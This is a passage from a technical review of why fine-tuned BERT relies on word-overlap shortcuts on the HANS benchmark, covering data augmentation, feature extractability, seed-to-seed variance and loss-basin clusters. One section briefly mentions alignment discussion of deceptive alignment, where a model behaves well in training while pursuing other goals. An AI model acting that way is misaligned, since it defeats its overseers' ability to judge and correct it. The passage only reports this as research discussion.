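On the relative clause subcase, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 33% to 77% with 405 added pairs and to 83% with 1,215, although the transformation that produced the added pairs doesn't create relative clauses. Min and colleagues take this as support for the missed connection hypothesis. Some of the gain came from BERT predicting non-entailment more often in general, since accuracy on entailed pairs fell. But for relative clauses it fell by only 10 points, while accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 50, so BERT had also become much better at telling valid from invalid inferences.

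BERT had become worse on passives. With 1,215 added training pairs, it rejected 33% of the valid inferences but only 13% of the invalid ones. The valid inferences reverse the two nouns, as in inferring "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists". The invalid ones keep the nouns in order, as in inferring "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". So BERT's errors on passives depended on the order of the nouns rather than their roles.

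Inversion also improved accuracy less for the other heuristics. Average accuracy on the heuristic-inconsistent pairs rose from 5% to 23% for the subsequence heuristic and from 13% to 18% for the constituent heuristic. Most of the subsequence gain came from NP/S, which rose from 2% to 50%, and NP/Z, which rose from 6% to 25%.

### A new shortcut instead of syntax

The results for passives suggest that inversion may have mainly taught BERT to reject hypotheses whose words come in a different order from the premise. That rule would give the right answer in the example with the banker and the tourists, because "called" comes before "the banker" in the premise but after it in the hypothesis. It would also explain why accuracy on entailed pairs fell most for passives and for hypotheses taken from relative clauses, since both reorder the premise's words.

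In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) observed this kind of replacement in an artificial task. They trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences of numbers. A "strong" feature, such as two identical numbers in a row, always indicated the right label. A "weak" feature, the presence of the number 2, usually occurred with the strong feature. They then added examples that contained only one of the two features.

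When these exceptions made up no more than about 1% of the training data, the network tended to switch to another rule based on the weak feature. It began to use the strong feature only when there were more exceptions. All the sets that Min and colleagues added are well below 1% of MNLI. The comparison is loose, because the network had no pretraining in which to learn the strong feature, but it is a reason not to treat every gain on HANS as a gain in syntax.

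An order rule doesn't account for all the gains from inversion. In NP/S pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise, so the words stay in the same order, yet accuracy rose by 48 points. The withheld-subcase experiment is better evidence on relative clauses, because its added data included valid inferences that reorder the premise (passives and clauses taken out of relative clauses). A simple order rule would therefore have failed in training, but BERT still got 84% of the invalid relative clause inferences right. It probably used some knowledge of the structure, perhaps combined with an order rule.

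### How easily a model can extract a feature

A network can contain syntactic information that is hard to extract, whereas the two hypotheses treat that information as either present or absent. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose that a fine-tuned model's choice between two features depends on how easily it can extract each one after pretraining and on how much evidence the training data contain against the worse one. In NLI, the better feature might be who did what to whom, and the worse one might be word overlap.

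They measure extractability with the minimum description length (MDL), which rewards features that a classifier learns quickly. The labelled examples come in blocks. For each block $i$, a classifier trained on the earlier blocks assigns a probability $p_i$ to the correct labels, and the losses add up:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_i -\log_2 p_i$$

The first block has no earlier ones, so its labels count as random guesses. An easily extracted feature has a low MDL because the classifier soon predicts it well. If $s$ is the spurious feature and $t$ is the target feature that always gives the right label, the relative extractability of the target is

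$$\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

A value above 1 means that the target feature is the easier one to extract.

In an artificial task, the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned to rely on the target even if only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was whether the first and last numbers match, its extractability relative to the spurious feature was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even with a large share of contradicting examples.

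Lovering and colleagues next fine-tuned pretrained models to recognize grammatical sentences. They built 20 datasets, each pairing a grammatical rule with a spurious feature. In one, the verb always agreed with its subject in grammatical sentences, but the noun just before the verb was also always singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer contradicting examples the model needed (for BERT, the rank correlation was −0.82). *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained by reward instead of labelled examples.

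On this account, BERT can represent subjects and objects and still rely on word overlap, because overlap is easier to extract and rarely leads to wrong answers on MNLI. That would explain why BERT does well on probes but poorly on HANS. It would also explain why models with more pretraining do better on HANS without added fine-tuning examples, if pretraining makes syntax easier to extract.

The evidence for applying this to HANS is indirect, though. The 20 datasets concern grammaticality rather than inference, and Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. It is also unclear how much contrary evidence MNLI contains by their measure, because the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic are 0.07% of all training pairs but 11% of the pairs with full overlap. In Lovering and colleagues' datasets, where about half the examples have the spurious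 feature, these two percentages never differ by more than a factor of two.

### Which explanation fits which construction

The missed connection hypothesis better explains the results for simple active sentences. Probes can tell BERT's subjects from its objects before fine-tuning, and 405 inverted sentences were enough to raise accuracy on the subject-object swap from 19% to 100%. The hypothesis also better explains the results for relative clauses, mainly because BERT handled that subcase without having seen it, while models without BERT's pretraining did not. The evidence for prepositional phrases is similar but weaker, since ESIM also reached 96% on the withheld non-entailment subcase.

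Passives are the best candidate for representational inadequacy, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have to learn this construction specifically for NLI. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) provide independent support in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* They taught BERT and two related models an invented verb that takes particular kinds of subjects and objects. The models applied these preferences to questions that kept the same word order, but did poorly on passives, where the order is reversed. They seemed to generalize by word order, much as BERT did after training on inversions.

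But the same researchers found that BERT does better with the passives of familiar verbs. After learning an invented noun in one kind of sentence with "spray" or "load", it predicted the noun's place correctly 89% of the time across 78 sentence structures, many of them passive. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) also reports that BERT distinguishes the thing given from its recipient in both active and passive sentences. HANS uses familiar verbs such as "helped" and "supported", so a failure with invented verbs can't fully explain the errors on it.

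Probes on a multilingual version of BERT are inconclusive too. In *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), classifiers trained to separate subjects from objects did not clearly assign the subjects of passives to either group. This could mean that the model represents passives poorly, but passive subjects do resemble both groups, since they have the grammatical position of a subject and the semantic role of an object.

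The augmentation experiments are weaker evidence than they seem that BERT doesn't represent the passive. The experiments that withheld passives with one label always kept passives with the opposite label in the training data, which made a new shortcut easy to learn. Withholding both kinds at once would have been a fairer test. Training on Min and colleagues' passivized sentences also did little to improve performance on HANS passives, but those examples paired an active premise with a passive hypothesis, while HANS pairs a passive premise with an active hypothesis. Their passive hypotheses also contain words such as "is" and "by" that the premise may lack, so many of the pairs don't contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. BERT may therefore represent the passive, but mostly for individual verbs or in a form that is hard to extract.

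The subsequence pairs support different explanations. BERT's agreement scores suggest that it can connect a verb with a distant subject, and its 93% accuracy on relative clauses attached to the subject, a subcase withheld from training, suggests that it can use this ability for inference. Inversion raised accuracy on the same subcase only from 7% to 13%, perhaps because swapping two nouns doesn't show that an unbroken string of words can be misleading. For MV/RR, accuracy stayed at 7% or below in both kinds of experiment, so BERT may lack the right analysis of sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced", which people often misread too.

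Most constituent pairs depend less on syntax than on words such as "unless" and "probably". Inverted sentences don't show what such words imply, so the small gain from inversion doesn't count against either hypothesis about syntax. BERT learned to separate "probably" from "certainly" when the added data covered other constituent subcases but neither kind of adverb. It got 84% of the non-entailments and 96% of the entailments right, which suggests that it already encoded the difference but had not been using it.

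## How much reliance varies between fine-tuning runs

A HANS score describes one set of trained weights, so it can be a poor guide to what BERT usually learns from MNLI. The first BERT model that researchers tested on HANS got none of the subject-object swaps right. McCoy and colleagues later trained 100 copies that differed only in random seed, and these averaged 19% on the swaps. Comparing the copies shows how much chance affects the result.

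### Nearly identical results on MNLI

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set. They also made many of the same mistakes. On average, a pair of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on less than 75%.

All 100 runs labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 development pairs correctly and 526 incorrectly, and they split exactly in half on only eight. Some of the shared errors probably come from wrong labels in the dataset. For example, one pair is labeled entailment although its hypothesis attributes a figure about empty hospital beds to a report that the premise never mentions. Other pairs that every run got wrong require counting or knowledge of the world, such as knowing that someone who nods isn't shaking their head.

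### Large differences on HANS

The same 100 models differed far more on HANS. The table gives their accuracy in percent. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from the mean.

| HANS category | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailment | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence, entailment | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Constituent, entailment | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
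| Lexical overlap, non-entailment (HANS-LO) | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

On HANS-LO, the worst run accepted 95% of the invalid inferences and the best accepted 45%. Even the best run relied heavily on word overlap, so the runs differ only in how strongly they follow the heuristic. The first BERT model's accuracy was 16%, one standard deviation below the mean, which is not unusual.

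Scores in the other two non-entailment categories stayed low in every run. Scores close to zero cannot vary much, but that explains only part of why these scores varied less than those on HANS-LO. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a score with mean $p$ can be at most $p(1-p)$. The observed variance is about 7% of this maximum on HANS-LO but only about 1% in the other two categories.

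The category averages hide some variation in individual subcases.

| Non-entailment subcase | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clause inside "if" or "unless" | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
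| Clause under verbs such as "said" | 2 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0 | 35 | 12 | 7 |

The first five rows make up HANS-LO. Accuracy on four of them varies widely between runs, but every run failed on the fifth, passives. Scores on the other rows are low, with clauses inside "if" or "unless" as the main exception. These clauses belong to the constituent category, whose average is still low, partly because hardly any run rejected the inference to a clause outside "if" or "unless", or to one joined by "or".

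A run that does well on one lexical overlap subcase tends to do well on the others. HANS-LO scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. Given the standard deviations of the five subcases, it would be about 6 if the subcase scores were uncorrelated and 13 if they were perfectly correlated, so the average correlation between subcases is roughly 0.8. The runs therefore seem to differ mainly in one general tendency, and much less in separate skills such as handling relative clauses.

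Earlier experiments had found similar variation in artificial tasks. In one that McCoy and colleagues cite, 50 copies of a network learned to replace symbols from training data that deliberately omitted certain kinds of example. All of them scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores on one set of new sequences ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. MNLI was not designed with such omissions, yet the 100 runs still varied, so training on a large collection of ordinary sentences can also fail to determine how a model handles unfamiliar examples.

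Models trained on artificial tasks can split more clearly by the rule they learn. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains small models on sequences of parentheses that fit both a nesting rule and a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. On new sequences where the rules disagree, 100% accuracy means that a model learned the nesting rule, and 0% means that it learned the counting rule. The BERT runs don't form two such groups on HANS-LO, since no run came near 100%.

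### Why thousands of pairs don't average out the differences

Random differences between runs don't cancel out on HANS-LO, even though it has 5,000 pairs. To explain why, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned several models ten times each and split the variance of the scores into two parts.

For a given run, let $C_i$ be 1 if the model labels pair $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy on $N$ pairs is the average of the $C_i$, and its variance across runs is

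$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first term measures how often individual labels change from run to run, and it shrinks as a test gets longer. The second term adds up the covariances between pairs. The covariance of two pairs is positive if the runs that get one right also tend to get the other right, and zero if the two results are unrelated. If many pairs change together, this term stays large however long the test is.

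The table below gives the square roots of these quantities for BERT-base, in percentage points. The last column compares their squares, because only the squares are additive.

| Test set | Total | Individual labels | Covariance | Covariance as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | About 44% |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | Over 99% |

Individual labels are about as stable on HANS as on MNLI. Multiplying the first term by $N$ gives the average variance of a single label, which is about 0.03 on both. But the changes on MNLI largely cancel out, while those on HANS go in the same direction.

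#### What independent pairs would give

Suppose that each of the 5,000 HANS-LO pairs had a 28% chance of a correct label in every run, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the score would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{5000}} \approx 0.0063$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. Nearly all runs would score between 26% and 30%. The actual standard deviation is 12 points, as large as that of a test with only 14 independent pairs.

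Weak correlations between pairs are enough to cause this much variation. There are about 12.5 million ways to choose two pairs from 5,000, so small covariances add up. An average correlation of only 0.07 would produce a standard deviation of 12 points.

#### Reconciling the two studies

Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points on HANS, which seems to contradict the 12 points in the 100-run study. But their figure is for the whole test set, and HANS-LO is one of six equal categories. If the other five didn't vary at all, a standard deviation of 12 points in one category would give an overall standard deviation of

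$$\frac{12}{6} = 2 \text{ points}$$

Variation in the other categories changes this only slightly if it is unrelated to HANS-LO. The remaining gap between 2 and 1.5 is small, given that ten runs provide only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The result is compatible with a true standard deviation of about 1 to 2.8 points.

#### Which pairs change together

Zhou and colleagues attribute the covariance to the similarity of pairs from the same template. When they ordered the pairs by template and plotted the correlations between them, they saw clear blocks of strongly correlated pairs, which did not appear for MNLI.

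Templates can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores also move together across subcases. Across the 100 runs, roughly 70% of the variance on HANS-LO comes from covariance between pairs in different subcases. Removing near-duplicates from each template would therefore leave most of the variation. More varied sentences would reduce it only if some of them tested something other than the general tendency that differs between runs.

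A model's score can be steady because the model consistently fails. Adjusted for test-set size, BERT-base's scores varied 11 times as much on HANS as on MNLI, while the older ESIM's scores varied slightly less on HANS than on MNLI. Consistent failure probably explains ESIM's stability, since an earlier ESIM model had rejected almost none of the invalid inferences.

### Real differences and test-set noise

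The covariance term also helps to separate real differences between models from luck on a particular test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asks how much runs would differ on an unlimited supply of examples from the same source. His estimate of that variance is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}(C_i)\right)$$

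The expression in brackets is the covariance term from the formula above, and for large $N$ the factor in front hardly matters.

Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. He estimated the real differences between the models at only 0.033 points. He also fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimated the real differences at 0.21 points. The top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

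By the same reasoning, real differences between Zhou and colleagues' BERT runs on MNLI have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, and the rest of the spread is noise. On HANS, almost all of the 1.5-point spread is real, meaning that the differences would persist on new pairs from the same templates, though they might not persist on other kinds of sentence.

This contrast also appears in image classification. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Real differences between them had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ImageNet's validation set and 0.257 on a set of sketches. He found larger differences on all three test sets that differed strongly from the training data, and says the reason is unknown.

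### Repeating the pretraining

The 100 runs all started from the same pretrained model, and McCoy and colleagues conjectured that results would vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made it possible to check this in *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, then fine-tuned each copy five times. The table shows how often two fine-tuned models gave the same label.

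| Test set | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment half | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Agreement on MNLI between models with the same pretraining almost matches the 93.1% from the 100-run study. Changing the pretraining run lowers agreement everywhere, which supports the conjecture. Sellam and colleagues stress that agreement drops more on the non-entailment half of HANS (6.4 points) than on MNLI (3.5 points). But disagreement rises by the same proportion on both, about 55%, from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on the non-entailment half of HANS. Pretraining therefore seems to add to the variation from fine-tuning without having a special effect on reliance on overlap. Accuracy on the non-entailment half varied by nearly 20 points across the pretrained copies.

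*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Users often treat such models as interchangeable, although they may behave differently outside that domain. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI fits this definition, because two runs with nearly the same MNLI accuracy can score 5% and 55% on HANS-LO.

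The same paper describes an experiment with five pretrained copies of BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times on MNLI. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. A test for differences between the five copies on HANS gave $F = 4.95$. Normally, $F$ is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and a value near 1 means that the groups don't differ. On this reading, the choice of pretrained copy accounts for about a sixth of the variance in HANS scores and fine-tuning for the rest. The paper's text and caption define $F$ in opposite ways, so this share is uncertain, but the normal definition agrees better with the MultiBERTs. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only five copies.

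Yang and Park (2026) found the opposite balance in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small networks on artificial statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, and then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The fine-tuning examples used cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test combined cities from both groups.

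Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each, with the examples in a different order each time. The order affected accuracy much less than the pretraining run did, except in networks with middling accuracy.

It isn't clear why fine-tuning matters more in BERT. The tasks and networks are very different, and BERT's fine-tuning runs also started from different classifier weights. One speculative explanation is that the released BERT-base model resembles the middling networks, which could learn the new task well or badly depending on the order of the examples. Together, the two results are a reason to vary both stages before drawing conclusions about a type of model.

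### Choosing among runs

Researchers usually train several models and keep the one with the best score on a development set. MNLI's development set is nearly useless for choosing a model that relies less on word overlap. In the underspecification experiment, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. With 100 models, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero. The runs' MNLI accuracies span about one percentage point, and part of that spread is noise.

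MNLI accuracy is also a poor guide to when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues tested models repeatedly during fine-tuning and found correlations above 0.95 between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on SNLI. Accuracy on these two datasets correlated only weakly with accuracy on the specially built test sets, and HANS accuracy fluctuated while MNLI accuracy followed a smooth curve.

They then chose the best checkpoint of each run directly, using 80% of HANS to choose and the remaining 20% to test. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between runs only fell from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

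One could instead fine-tune 100 models and keep the one with the best HANS-LO score. Because the differences between the models are real, that model would probably also do well on new pairs from the same templates. But HANS would no longer be an independent test of it, and its advantage might not extend to other tests.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) illustrates the risk with image classifiers. It measures how often one can prove that small changes to an image won't alter the model's label. The correlation between models' results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits but as low as 31.1% for another dataset, Mars Frost, where the best models on the first test set were often ordinary on the second.

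Researchers also can't pick a reliable seed number in advance. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds across standard language tasks, partly to test a common belief that 42 works especially well, and finds that none is consistently better.

### Comparing training methods

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes BERT once in the ordinary way and once with a new method, and HANS-LO accuracy rises by 10 points. If the method has no effect, the difference between two single runs still has a standard deviation of

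$$\sqrt{12^2 + 12^2} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

More than half of such comparisons would show a gap of at least 10 points in either direction. A gain of this size in one run is therefore almost no evidence that the method works.

Averaging several runs helps, but slowly. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each method is about

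$$n \approx 15.7 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma = 12$, a 20-point difference requires about 6 runs per method, a 10-point difference 23 and a 5-point difference 90.

Min and colleagues' results for inverted sentences easily meet this standard. If their 15 augmented runs vary as much as the 100 ordinary ones, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points. Even the 18-point gain from their smallest augmentation set is more than five times that error.

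BERT's gains on HANS subcases withheld from the added training data also exceed the variation between ordinary runs, although each figure comes from a single run. BERT reached 84% on withheld relative clauses and 98% on withheld clauses under verbs such as "said", while the best of the 100 ordinary runs reached 67% and 42%. The drop on withheld conjunctions from 39% to 8% is less certain, since one ordinary run scored 12%.

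Variation between seeds remains a problem for much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed made more difference than any change of data or training recipe in fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

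As with BERT, some behaviors varied much less between seeds than others. The models from all three seeds reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

#### Differences that seeds don't explain

Repeated runs measure only the variation from random choices within one training setup. The 100 runs averaged about 57% on all of HANS, while Zhou and colleagues' runs of the same model averaged 61.6% on a fifth of it. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average of ten runs should be accurate to about half a point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups used different code, and details of their training setups may explain the gap. Researchers testing a new method therefore need to compare it with a baseline trained using the same code rather than with a score from another paper.

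#### Accounting for seeds and test items together

Sellam and colleagues developed a procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap for comparing methods when both the models and the test items are samples. To compare two methods, it repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a new set of pretraining runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats. If several fine-tuning runs share a pretrained model, average their results.
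2. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods on these samples.

The spread of the differences shows how uncertain the result is. The share of differences that go against the improvement serves as a p-value, and a small value is evidence that the improvement is real. If both methods start from the same pretrained models, each draw uses the same models for both, which removes much of the noise.

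A study of gender bias shows why it matters to resample both the pretraining runs and the test items. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of training BERT on text with swapped pronouns. One seemed to reduce the bias more, with a p-value of 0.005 when they resampled only the pretraining runs and 0.053 when they resampled only the test items. When they resampled both, the p-value was 0.132, too high to rule out chance.

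On HANS, sampling individual pairs would still understate the uncertainty about other sentences, because pairs from the same template are so similar. Sampling whole templates or subcases would be more cautious. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts of the variance separately, to show whether a model's individual labels are unstable or many similar examples change together.

When models either learn a rule or don't, the share of successful runs is more informative than an average. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), a study of shortcuts in small networks, uses 30 seeds per setting in its main experiments and counts a run as successful only if, at some point in training, it correctly labels all 2,048 examples that contradict the shortcut. None of the 100 BERT runs would meet that standard on HANS-LO, so their full range of scores is more useful than the share of successes.

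### What alignment researchers infer

Some AI alignment researchers discuss this kind of variation as path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly affect what a model does in unfamiliar situations.

The post discusses what this would mean for inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system's actual goals match the ones its training was meant to instill. If path dependence is high, researchers have to consider what the model is like at each stage of training, and early changes could have a large effect on the result.

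*How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses the same distinction to ask whether a model might behave well in training while pursuing other goals. It considers one scenario in which different training runs can produce very different models (high path dependence) and another in which they produce similar ones (low path dependence). The talk treats both as plausible because there is little evidence about which better describes machine learning.

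The BERT experiments suggest that how much fine-tuning runs vary depends on the behavior. Path dependence was low on MNLI and on passives, where all 100 runs did about equally well or equally badly, and high on subject-object swaps. Yang and Park's results fit the idea that early training matters most, but the 100 BERT runs diverged even though they shared the same pretraining. These experiments measure how models label sentences or calculate angles, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a system's goals would vary in the same way.

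## What separates the runs inside the network

A network's weights are at a local minimum when no small change to them lowers the loss, and a network as large as BERT can have many such minima. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that their 100 BERT models differ on HANS because many local minima fit MNLI about equally well. The minimum a run reaches would then be essentially arbitrary and could depend on the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training pairs.

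"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" suggests two ways to reduce the variation between runs. Models with stronger built-in assumptions might favor some minima over others, and training data that cover more constructions might remove the minima that ignore those constructions. The paper also points out that people who hear very different sentences as children end up with similar grammars, so learners don't have to vary this much.

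HANS scores describe only the models' answers, so they can't test the conjecture. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared the weights of the same 100 models.

### Straight lines between models

A fine-tuned model's weights form one long list of numbers, $\theta$. Two such lists, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, can be mixed weight by weight:

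$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The mixture is model A at $\alpha = 1$, model B at $\alpha = 0$, and their average at $\alpha = 0.5$. Each mixture is a network we can run on MNLI. The two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole line, and separated by a barrier if it rises in between.

The barrier height measures how far the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of a mixture rises above the value expected from the two models' own losses:

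$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \sup_{\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big]$$

Here "sup" stands for the largest value along the line. This measure can miss a bump if the loss first falls on both sides of it. Juneja and colleagues therefore define the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

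$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \sup_{\gamma,\,\beta}\ \mathrm{BH}(\theta_\gamma, \theta_\beta)$$

The losses in the following table are invented to show the difference.

| Invented pair | Loss of B | One quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Loss of A | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
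| Second pair | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the second pair, no mixture has a higher loss than the two models, so the barrier height is zero. But the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.48 between the two low points, and the convexity gap measures this rise.

A basin is a region without such bumps. Formally, Juneja and colleagues call a region an $\epsilon$-convex basin if, for any models $w_1, \dots, w_n$ in it and any non-negative shares $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1,

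$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k w_k\Big) \le \epsilon + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathcal{L}(w_k)$$

Any two models in such a basin have a convexity gap of at most $\epsilon$. The reverse doesn't follow, because a mixture of three models can have a high loss even if every pair is well connected. Juneja and colleagues plotted loss surfaces through three models and found a small central bump when all three had similar HANS-LO scores, and a much larger one when they didn't.

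### Two clusters among the 100 models

Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap for every pair of models, using the loss on 512 MNLI validation examples at steps of one tenth along the line between the two models. They then used spectral clustering to group models with small gaps between them. The clustering did not use HANS scores, yet the two clusters differ clearly on HANS-LO. The table gives mean accuracy, with standard deviations in parentheses.

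| Test | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS-LO | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |

No model in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on HANS-LO. The researchers compared the five best and five worst models on this test and found that models within each group were well connected to each other, but barriers separated the two groups. This was unexpected because earlier studies of image classifiers had found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in a single basin.

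The clusters explain only part of the variation between runs. Given their sizes and means, the difference between them accounts for

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.12 \times 20.5^2}{12.3^2} \approx 29\%$$

of the variance in HANS-LO scores, where 12.3 is the standard deviation for all 100 models implied by the table. Almost all the rest is variation inside the larger cluster, which contains both the best model, at 55%, and models that do hardly better than the smaller cluster's.

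A model's position is more informative than its cluster. Models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one. Even when Juneja and colleagues halved the sample to 256 examples, the correlation between HANS-LO accuracy and a model's position relative to the two cluster centers was −0.65, so position accounted for 42% of the variance in accuracy.

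Sharp minima alone don't seem to explain the barriers. A minimum is sharp if a tiny change to the weights can raise the loss a lot, and some researchers believe that flatter minima generalize better. If the low-scoring models had sharp minima, the loss would rise between them too, but these models are well connected to each other. Sharpness also predicted HANS-LO accuracy much less well than the clusters did.

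Mixtures of two low-scoring models had a much lower loss on HANS-LO than either model alone. The smaller cluster's basin therefore contains better weights than those fine-tuning found, at least by this measure. Accuracy didn't rise as consistently as the loss fell, so some of the drop in loss may come from less confident wrong answers.

### When a better constituent score is a bad sign

Juneja and colleagues at first call the models with high HANS-LO scores "generalizing" and those with low scores "heuristic". These names don't fit the results on the constituent heuristic. Models that do well on that heuristic's non-entailment pairs tend to belong to the smaller cluster, which does badly on HANS-LO. These models also tend to do worse on MNLI and most other parts of HANS.

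Juneja and colleagues explain this by arguing that the constituent heuristic requires some syntax. A model has to recognize clauses to accept "The actor slept" because it is a complete clause of "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist". A model that has learned little syntax can't apply the heuristic, so it may avoid the error for the wrong reason. On this view, models in the larger cluster have learned some syntax and misuse it, while those in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

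The explanation is incomplete. The heuristics are nested, so a model that followed only the lexical overlap heuristic would also score 0% on the non-entailed constituent pairs. A model that scores higher must have some other basis for rejecting entailment, which could be a rule about words like "unless" or "probably" that doesn't require syntax. Such a rule would help on some constituent pairs but not on subject-object swaps, which contain no such word. Comparing the clusters on each subcase would test this idea.

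The scores involved are low in any case, and even the best of the 100 runs accepted most of the invalid constituent inferences.

The clusters may instead differ in whether their models use word order at all, not in whether they use syntax. Juneja and colleagues reject this idea because the clusters predict accuracy on the subsequence pairs poorly, although the smaller cluster tends to do worse on them. The poor prediction is weak evidence against the idea, since all 100 runs did badly on those pairs, leaving little variation to predict.

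### Paraphrases and grammatical sentences

The same analysis gave two clusters on QQP, a dataset where a model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on it and tested them on PAWS-QQP, which contains pairs with rearranged words, such as "Is a contagious yawn also fake?" and "Is a fake yawn also contagious?" The larger cluster did slightly better, with an average F1 score of 43.6%, compared with 42.4% for the smaller one.

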